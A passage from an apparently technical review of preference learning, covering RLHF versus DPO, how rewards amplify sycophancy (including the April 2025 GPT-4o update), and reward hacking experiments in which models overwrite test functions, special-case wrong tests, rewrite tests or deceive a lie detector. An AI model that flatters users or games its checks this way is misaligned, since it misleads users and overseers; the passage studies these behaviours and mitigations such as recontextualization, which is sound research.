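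More preference data should also eventually close the gap, because enough examples would teach the policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data varied. The researchers suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to close it.

### What models can represent and what data can teach

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible causes of the gap. The first is that a reward model or a policy may be unable to represent the ideal solution, a problem that would remain even with unlimited data.

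| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Prediction with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win; if both have the same limits, RLHF equals offline DPO and online DPO can beat them |

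The predicted advantage of online DPO in the last row comes from new human information as well as new answers, so it need not conflict with the argument that sampling adds no information. In this theory, online DPO learns people's true preferences about each new pair, whereas Swamy's reward model can only extrapolate from old pairs.

The second cause is limited data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n labelled pairs, the reward model's squared error scales as k·log(d)/n and DPO's as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's squared error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

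Learning a policy with DPO is difficult because the policy has to choose the first token before the rest of the answer exists. That choice must reflect the value of every continuation, weighted by how likely the starting model is to generate it. This weighted value can depend on all the features, even if the reward depends on only a few.

The clear advantage for reward models comes from an estimator that considers only small sets of features, but this estimator usually requires too much computation to use. A practical estimator's guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/√n. In the range where the paper proves a lower bound on DPO's error, this guarantee is no better than DPO's.

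Small experiments with GPT-2 Large and safety preferences matched most of the predictions. With a perfect reward and a policy whose first half was frozen, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a restricted reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO did better. As the number of labelled pairs fell from 9,000 to 1,000, separate reward models increasingly outperformed the rewards implied by DPO policies. Swamy's summarization gap did not depend on the amount of data in this way, so limited data may explain less of it than this theory suggests.

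### The case for offline data

Some of DPO's faults come from its loss and would remain even with better data. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO cannot improve a model on prompts the model handles badly without also moving it away from ideal behaviour on prompts it already handles perfectly. The proof covers a broad family of similar losses and requires only mild assumptions about the data.

DPO also tends to concentrate on one answer. In one simulation, the ideal policy gave three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but DPO with a very weak penalty put nearly all the probability on the first. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, whatever the value of β, so the formal optimum doesn't depend on the starting model.

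EXPO, an alternative offline loss, recovered the three probabilities without sampling from the model during training. It also had higher win rates than DPO on real preference data with a 2.8B model. A better offline loss might therefore close some of the gap to online training that researchers attribute to sampling. The main experiments don't measure how much, because they compare EXPO with other offline methods.

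The practical argument for offline data is its lower cost, especially for agents that use outside services. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. With GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Offline training on stored searches had no such fees. Collecting those searches also required web access, but other developers can reuse them.

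OffSeeker was trained with SFT on 33,000 recorded searches, then with DPO on 21,000 pairs. DPO improved its scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. OffSeeker scored 26.6% on a Chinese web-search benchmark, slightly above the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online RL. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker and was also trained with online RL, scored 31.8% on that benchmark and beat OffSeeker on three of the six. These agents were all trained on different data, so we can't tell from their scores whether online RL was worth its cost.

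OffSeeker's own SFT model wrote the answers in the DPO pairs, and another language model scored them. The training was therefore offline only in the sense that the pairs never changed. A direct test of online sampling would start from the same SFT model, keep the same scorer and sample new pairs during training.

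## Sycophancy and the reward's preference for agreement

A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false or unsound belief. A common explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences makes such answers more common. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this explanation much of its early support in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

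They also followed a 52-billion-parameter assistant through RL. It increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. The assistant trained on its own text against a learned reward throughout, so these results can't separate the effects of on-policy sampling from those of the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that includes both.

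### How far a reward for agreement moves a model

They start from the ideal reweighting under a KL penalty, which the first section introduced:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

In this formula, a larger β means stronger optimization, so β here is the reciprocal of the penalty strength that earlier sections called β. The formula leads to the same covariance formula that Cho and colleagues used for refusals.

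For sycophancy, take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p1 be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user and p0 the share that correct the user. Let m1 and m0 be the averages of exp(βr) within those two groups, and Z its average over all the starting model's answers. Corollary 2 of the paper then simplifies the covariance formula to

change in the rate of agreement = p1 · p0 · (m1 − m0) / Z

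The values p1 and p0 come from the starting model, and the gap m1 − m0 comes from the reward. If agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and β = 1, then m1 is about 2.72 and m0 is 1.

| Agreement before training | Reward for agreeing, β = 1 | Reward for agreeing, β = 3 | Same reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 1% |

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident of the facts has almost no agreement to amplify. The second row shows that this protection weakens as optimization gets stronger.

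Optimization can make agreement less common even when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correcting answer in ten earns 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and with β = 0.5 its rate rises from 30% to 34%. With β = 2, optimization favors the few corrections that earn 3 so strongly that the rate falls from 30% to 7%. A developer who measures only average rewards could predict the wrong direction under strong optimization.

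### From labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues show that, for a given prompt, a learned reward can get a preference for agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing answers helps to rank them against each other but gives no information about agreement.

They measure labeller bias as the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these mixed pairs. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups. Labellers who choose agreement 60% of the time create a difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the example with β = 1, that would raise agreement from 30% to 39%. The difference of 1 in the table corresponds to labellers who choose agreement 73% of the time.

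Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% beat them only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their average reward is lower than that of corrections, because a 1% win rate corresponds to a very low score.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in three public datasets as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result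 in all three.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

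So human labels don't always favour sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias towards sycophancy is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the misconception in the prompt.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions where the user adds a doubtful suggestion or objects to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

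Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrective answers on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. Corrective answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, so the theory predicts that weak optimization would make a model *less* sycophantic on those prompts.

The 30–40% figure is rough. The two instructions also changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. In one of their listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so if the figure includes those prompts, some of the measured preference for agreement is harmless.

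They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. A different model, trained with SFT, wrote N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The effect of selection also depends on how often the model agrees before selection. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four samples are corrections. A model that agrees in 30% of its samples would then agree in 76% of its selected answers, and one that agrees in 1% of its samples would agree in 3.9%.

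A reward that favours agreement is expected to select it. It is more informative that gaps measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N changes no weights, so the effect doesn't require a model to train on its own outputs. But it still uses the model's own samples, so the test doesn't show what the same reward would do with answers from other sources.

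A public checkpoint trained with PPO from the same SFT model was also more sycophantic than that model. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the comparison doesn't vary the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy changing after a change in rewards is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

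OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The formula shows how this could happen without any single signal changing. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for corrections than for agreement, while user ratings are 2 points higher for agreement. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the total reward is 0.7 higher for correction, and with β = 1 a starting agreement rate of 30% falls to 18%. If the primary reward's weight drops to 60%, the total is 0.2 higher for agreement, and the same starting rate rises to 34%.

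OpenAI describes its models as writing their own answers during RL in every such update, so on-policy sampling alone probably doesn't explain what was new in this one. But the update also changed memory handling and added fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes. It called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before launch were also poorly suited to finding the problem. Its deployment process had no sycophancy evaluation, and its trials with a small number of users gave good results. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

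### Changing the reward during training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. The judge's scoring rules either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, models trained under the emphasizing rules agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained under the suppressing rules.

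Both groups trained on their own samples, so the difference comes from the reward. The difference is small, given that the researchers had searched for 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees:

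corrected reward = r(x,y) − λ · A(x,y), with λ = max( 0, (1/β) · ln(m1/m0) )

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. In the first example λ is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing, so a model that starts at 30% stays at 30%. If the reward already favours correction, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

They prove that this correction changes the policy that ordinary RLHF would reach as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping it from agreeing more often than the starting model. It preserves the relative probabilities among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. The correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what the starting model already had.

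Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy, but that experiment used best-of-N sampling. In training, the developer would need to know which prompts contain false beliefs. The agreement detector would also have to withstand optimization, since a model could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, and a shared one holds the rate steady only on average.

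Changing the reward isn't the only option. Recontextualization, which the next section covers, also reduced sycophancy, by changing the prompt between sampling and training.

### Sycophancy after each stage of training

If sycophancy came mainly from rewards, it should appear mostly after SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open models with public checkpoints from every training stage. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (built on Llama 3.1), went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers on three kinds of test.

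| Test and model | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the user's opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Sharing the user's opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Dropping a correct answer under pushback, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping a correct answer under pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Validating the user in personal matters, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
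| Validating the user in personal matters, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Social sycophancy, shown in the last two rows, rose almost entirely during SFT, which involves no reward. When a third model, SmolLM3, is included, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of social sycophancy.

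The opinion results fit that conclusion less well. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came during RLVR, the only stage in which it trained on its own samples. Rewarding correctness doesn't obviously encourage a model to adopt users' opinions, so the increase may be a side effect of training. A run with random rewards on the same prompts would help show whether the content of the reward mattered.

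Rewards may also have affected SFT indirectly. Other models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. Across five model families, pretrained models already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But the pretrained models they could test mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. The post-trained versions of these models gave in more often, and did so already after SFT. DPO then reduced the behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

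Measuring log-odds separates how strongly a suggestion pushes a model from how strongly the model favored its original answer. If the correct option leads a wrong one by 3 in log-odds and the suggestion removes 2, the answer stays the same. If the lead is only 1, the same suggestion changes the answer. Post-training made these leads about two to twenty times larger, so a model can change fewer answers without giving the user's claim any less weight.

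None of this contradicts the formula, which describes the change from a starting model, not why that model agrees as often as it does. If SFT raises agreement from 1% to 30%, a later reward has far more agreement to amplify. Also, neither pipeline in the table includes online RL against a reward model of human preferences, the case Shapira and colleagues analyse.

### Preference labels on other models' answers

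An experiment could separate the effects of the reward from those of sampling by applying the same biased preferences to off-policy answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer after a user objects, averaged over 11 objections. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO on other models' answers, then stayed about the same through RLVR.

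In about half of the DPO pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%.

The swap left the prompts, answers and loss unchanged, so the labels account for the whole 34-point difference. The model being trained wrote none of the answers, so preference training can raise sycophancy without on-policy sampling. Lowering the probability of the rejected answers also seems to matter. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other losses that contrast better and worse answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

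Yet these labels did not favour agreement. About 6% of the preferred answers and about 6% of the rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. If the argument about mixed pairs is right, sycophancy should fall.

Blank and colleagues' explanation is that DPO learns whatever distinguishes the two models that wrote the training answers. If one model writes every preferred answer and another every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so when it writes the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, this reward is higher for giving in to the user, even if no training pair contains an example of it. Across 15 pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy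 rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio may partly reflect a difference in ability. Still, the result limits how much biased labels can explain. Shapira and colleagues treat each prompt separately and assume unlimited comparisons, whereas a real model can generalize a preference from ordinary prompts to prompts where a user is wrong. A reward gap can therefore arise without biased labels on mixed pairs, and a search for sycophantic examples may miss its cause. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the effect.

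A full comparison would use one reward, known to favor agreement, to score both the model's own answers and another model's answers to the same prompts, then repeat both runs with a reward that neither favors nor penalizes agreement. Neither Shapira's group nor Blank's ran this comparison.

The formula suggests the result would depend on the starting rates and the loss. Suppose a student agrees with false beliefs 1% of the time, a teacher agrees 30% of the time, and the reward is the one from the first example, with β = 1. Ideal RL on the student's own answers would bring the student's rate to 2.7%. SFT on the teacher's answers, reweighted by the same reward, would bring it to 54%. DPO on the teacher's answers would ideally end at 2.7%, as RL does, because its solution reweights the student's starting probabilities regardless of which model wrote the pairs. If the starting rates were swapped,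 the RL and SFT results would swap too.

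## Reward hacking when the reward is fixed and the samples change

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The usual explanation is that the reward function gives a high score to some trick, the model finds the trick by chance, and training makes it common. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every run, the model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 RL steps, and it ended up cheating 79% of the time.

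A reward can only reinforce a trick that appears in the samples. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) hold a faulty checker fixed and work out when hacks become more common relative to correct answers. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the correct answer, the hack and the wrong answer each have one adjustable score, the hack gains probability relative to the correct answer only if it is already more common. Lochab and colleagues found the same drift between two correct answers.

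Real hacks often start out much rarer than correct answers but still become more common. One likely reason is that a single trick works on every problem, so learning it on one prompt carries over to the rest, while learning a correct solution helps less with the next problem. On problems the model can't solve, the hack may also be the only answer that gets any reward. Because the model trains on its own samples, hacks contribute more to the next update once they make up more of the rewarded answers.

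So it should be possible to change how much a model hacks by changing its samples, even if the reward stays the same.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling changes no weights, so it shows what a faulty reward can do by selection alone. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are hacks, and a reward model ranks the honest answers correctly but places every hack above them. An honest answer at the 60th percentile of reward has a true quality of 0.60, and a hack has a true quality of 0.

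| Samples (N) | Selected answer is a hack | Average reward percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 98 | 0.04 |

In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising with N, while true quality rises and then collapses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, as N grows, average true quality either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. Although the theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it therefore allows for rewards that never lead to hacking.

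Another experiment tested trained reward models. A 1.4B Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. Small reward models selected the answers, after training on the larger model's preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true quality peaked and then fell as N, the number of answers to choose from, increased, as in the table. The remedy was to stop at the best N or to select less greedily, and both require some measurements of true quality.

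As with sycophancy, the starting rate matters too. If only 0.1% of the answers in the example were hacks, best-of-64 would return a hack about 6% of the time instead of 96%.

The prompt can change how often a model writes hacks, again without training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions could start to game tasks after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts included in the prompt.

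### Honest answers written under a dishonest prompt

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the context in which a model writes its answers can teach it to hack even if no hack is ever reinforced. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple Python problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

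They built the training set in three steps:

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. The model wrote ten answers to each problem, and the researchers used a language model as a judge to select honest ones.
3. They removed any hacks that remained and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples.

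They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, including the reasoning, with or without the original system prompt. In two further arms, they trained only on hacks. They tested all the models on new problems of the same kind.

| Training answers | System prompt during training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest only | Same as during sampling | Lower than before training |
| Honest only | Removed | Clearly higher than before training |
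| Hacks only | Same as during sampling | Slightly higher than with honest answers and no prompt |
| Hacks only | Removed | Highest |

The first two rows use the same answers and filter. Removing the system prompt was enough to turn a decrease in hacking into an increase.

The second and third rows are nearly tied, but the model in the third row trained on hacks that its prompt had asked for, so it may have learned to hack mainly when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt is a fairer comparison for training on honest answers without the prompt, and it led to more hacking.

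### What the honest answers contained

The final programs did not exploit the tests, but the reasoning before them often showed signs of reward hacking. In the training set, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one trace, the model considered a conditional that would work around the incorrect expectations, then decided to "implement the correct logic first". The "perfect labels" in the title therefore refer only to the final answers.

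Training on honest answers could increase hacking if it makes a model consider special-casing more often. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of its answers and goes through with it in half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. Training on honest answers that often discuss tests might make it consider special-casing in 50% of its answers but go through with it in only 20% of those, which would double the hack rate to 10%. If the model instead considered special-casing in 90% of its answers both before and after training, the same drop in how often it goes through with it would lower the hack rate from 45% to 18%.

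This fits what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In each model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

That experiment also bears on whether the answers carried hidden traces of the prompt. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" found that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. This usually requires the two models to be closely related, so it doesn't easily explain an effect that also appears in other models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so hidden traces may have added to it.

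Hacks that the judge missed are a less likely explanation. It missed two or three special-cased programs, but the researchers found and removed them. They also first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where no judge is needed to tell a hack from an honest choice.

The experiment did not include an arm that trains on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose in that arm, the reasoning couldn't be the whole cause. I'd guess that most of the effect would disappear, because the model openly discusses the tests in many of the traces.

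The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. It matters because even a perfect filter on final answers doesn't remove everything a prompt puts into the samples.

### Recontextualization

The same group then reversed the contrast in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, and training pairs those answers with a prompt that permits or requests it. The faulty reward does not change.

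Both experiments rely on the same piece of mathematics. Let g be the prompt used to generate an answer and t the prompt used in training. If every answer gets the same positive weight, the average update is

E[ ∇ log π(y|t) ] = −∇ KL( π(·|g) ‖ π(·|t) ), with y from π(·|g) and π(·|g) held fixed

If the prompts g and t are the same, the zero-gradient identity from the first section applies, and training doesn't change the model on average. If they differ, training moves the model's behaviour under t towards its behaviour under g. In the perfect-labels experiment, this moved the model's ordinary behaviour towards how it reasons when told to hack. In recontextualization, it moves behaviour under a permissive prompt towards good behaviour.

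The faulty reward works against the pull. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its answers under a neutral prompt, 5% under a prompt that forbids hacking and 30% under one that permits it. A hack always gets a higher reward than an answer without one, and the developer trains on the highest-reward answer out of every four.

- **Neutral prompt throughout:** 34% of the selected answers are hacks. That is above the current 10%, so training increases hacking.
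- **Forbidding prompt for sampling, permissive prompt for training:** 19% of the selected answers are hacks. That is below the current 30%, so training reduces hacking under the permissive prompt.

With the best of 16, the second figure would be 56%, and the reward would have the larger effect. The permissive prompt may also help because any hack that gets through appears as a response to a request, so training on it may do less to encourage unrequested hacking.

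### Results in four environments

The researchers compared ordinary training with recontextualization under several faulty training signals.

| Task | What the signal favours | Ordinary training | Recontextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests with a stated scoring rule, such as a keyword count | A high score on the rule | More gaming of the rule | Less gaming than before training |
| Python problems with one wrong test | Passing all the tests | More special-cased programs | Better behaviour, especially when sampling forbids hacks and training requests them |
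| Emails screened by a lie detector that catches 70% of lies | Lies that the detector misses | More deception than with recontextualization | Less deception and a higher true reward |
| General chat | Quality and sycophancy together | More sycophancy | Similar quality with less sycophancy |

The chat task in the first row has the most informative controls. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, gaming increased, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. To prevent this increase, the training prompt had to be more permissive than the sampling prompt.

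The wording of the training prompt also mattered. When sampling used the neutral prompt, training prompts that were irrelevant or discouraged gaming didn't help. A vague request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the exact trick, so a developer may not need to know in advance how a model will cheat.

Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts and the rest of the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. Recontextualization also uses the developer's suspicion about what might go wrong and what the model has learned about the meaning of the words that describe it, which helps reconcile the results with the theorem.

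The lie-detector result is the weakest of the four. It came from GRPO, while the others came from fine-tuning on selected answers. Because the two prompts differed, GRPO's importance ratio often fell outside the clipping limits, and many answers contributed nothing to the update. The researchers later found that random prompts, or ordinary training with artificially skewed ratios, did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come largely from making smaller updates. They now recommend a different ratio, and the conference abstract now lists overwriting evaluation functions in place of deception among the prevented behaviours.

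GRPO also subtracts the mean reward, which removes the pull in the formula above when all the answers score equally. Success with fine-tuning on selected answers therefore does not guarantee success with GRPO.

### The cost to instruction following

A model trained on honest answers to the instruction "lie to the user" may learn to ignore instructions. Every training prompt in the lie-detector experiment asked for a lie, but only about 25% of the model's answers were deceptive at the start.

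The researchers found that recontextualization did some damage. On IFEval, ordinary training improved GPT-4.1-mini's instruction following, while recontextualization improved it less or slightly reduced it. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not consistently decline. In the lie-detector experiment, recontextualization reduced instruction following relative to ordinary training when the detector was weak, but not when it caught 95% of lies. Recontextualized models were also harder to make misbehave on request, which is a drawback for a developer who needs to test for the behaviour.

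With the stronger detector, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, slightly better than the 6.0% with recontextualization, and earned more true reward. Recontextualization is most useful when the reward is bad and hard to fix.

The researchers name off-policy training as another possible drawback, because algorithms designed for on-policy data may work poorly with the change of prompt, as happened with clipping.

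### Prompts that disappear before the test

Removing a training prompt before testing can make a method look better than it is, because the model may have learned to misbehave only when the prompt is present. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization and examined it in seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt could keep a trait from appearing once the prompt was removed. Rephrasing the prompt during training reduced this effect, but the model then also showed more of the unwanted trait.

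Their main target is inoculation prompting, a related method that adds a request for the misbehaviour to the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen 2 7B base model on a fixed set of programs that were all hacks. Adding a request to hack led to fewer hacks and more correct programs at test time, although the training answers and the weight given to each were unchanged. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so conditionalization probably wasn't the whole explanation. The method seems less reliable in RL, where *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that it only partially protects against hacking.

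Recontextualization has better evidence against this objection. The researchers also tested their models under prompts that encouraged misbehaviour, similar to the training prompts. Hack rates were highest under these prompts, but the improvement over ordinary training was also largest. A model that had merely learned to hack only under permissive prompts should have improved least on this test.

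These experiments show that the context in which answers are sampled can change how much a model hacks, even when the reward or filter stays the same. They provide little evidence about on-policy and off-policy data in general. The perfect-labels experiment and recontextualization are both off-policy, because they train on answers written under a different prompt, but they move hacking in opposite directions.

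### A few hacks in the demonstrations

Comparisons of SFT and RL on the same hackable task address the general question more directly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes, even if the model changed the target or made the test always return "True". Since the puzzle's true answer is easy to check, the researchers could count hacks exactly.

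They first trained eight models with GRPO, all on this faulty reward. Only two learned to hack it, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

Next, they collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the same faulty reward. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without any encouragement. SFT on this data left hack rates on the puzzle near zero. But when RL followed, several models that hadn't learned to hack before did so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hack rate of 96%, though Llama-3.1-8B still didn't hack.

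The SFT stage used the faulty signal to filter another model's answers, and the RL stage used the same signal to reward the model's own. Imitation pushes a model towards the share of hacks in its data, here about one in eighty, but not beyond it. RL draws new samples after each update, so if the model starts to hack more, the next batch contains more hacks. This is probably the clearest case in which on-policy training makes things worse, although the two stages also differ in loss, length and starting point.

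The demonstrations affected which hack the models used as well as how often they hacked. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from RL alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. To check that the share of hacks mattered, the researchers also built datasets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. In three small models, hacking generally started later with 5% than with the larger shares.

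Removing every hack from the demonstrations and repeating the same RL kept hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Removing the hacks didn't help in the perfect-labels experiment. The difference may be that o4-mini wrote its solutions under an ordinary prompt, so the honest ones were less likely to be full of plans to pass the test at any cost. Filtering may work well when hacks are occasional accidents, but badly when the whole dataset comes from a context that encourages them.

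### Demonstrations or distillation before the same RL

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, varied which model wrote the answers in the stage before RL. Their tasks were open-ended science questions, and a Qwen3-32B judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. One group of models was first trained with SFT on answers from a larger teacher that could see the rubric, and the other with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. Both groups then went through RL with the same judge and settings.

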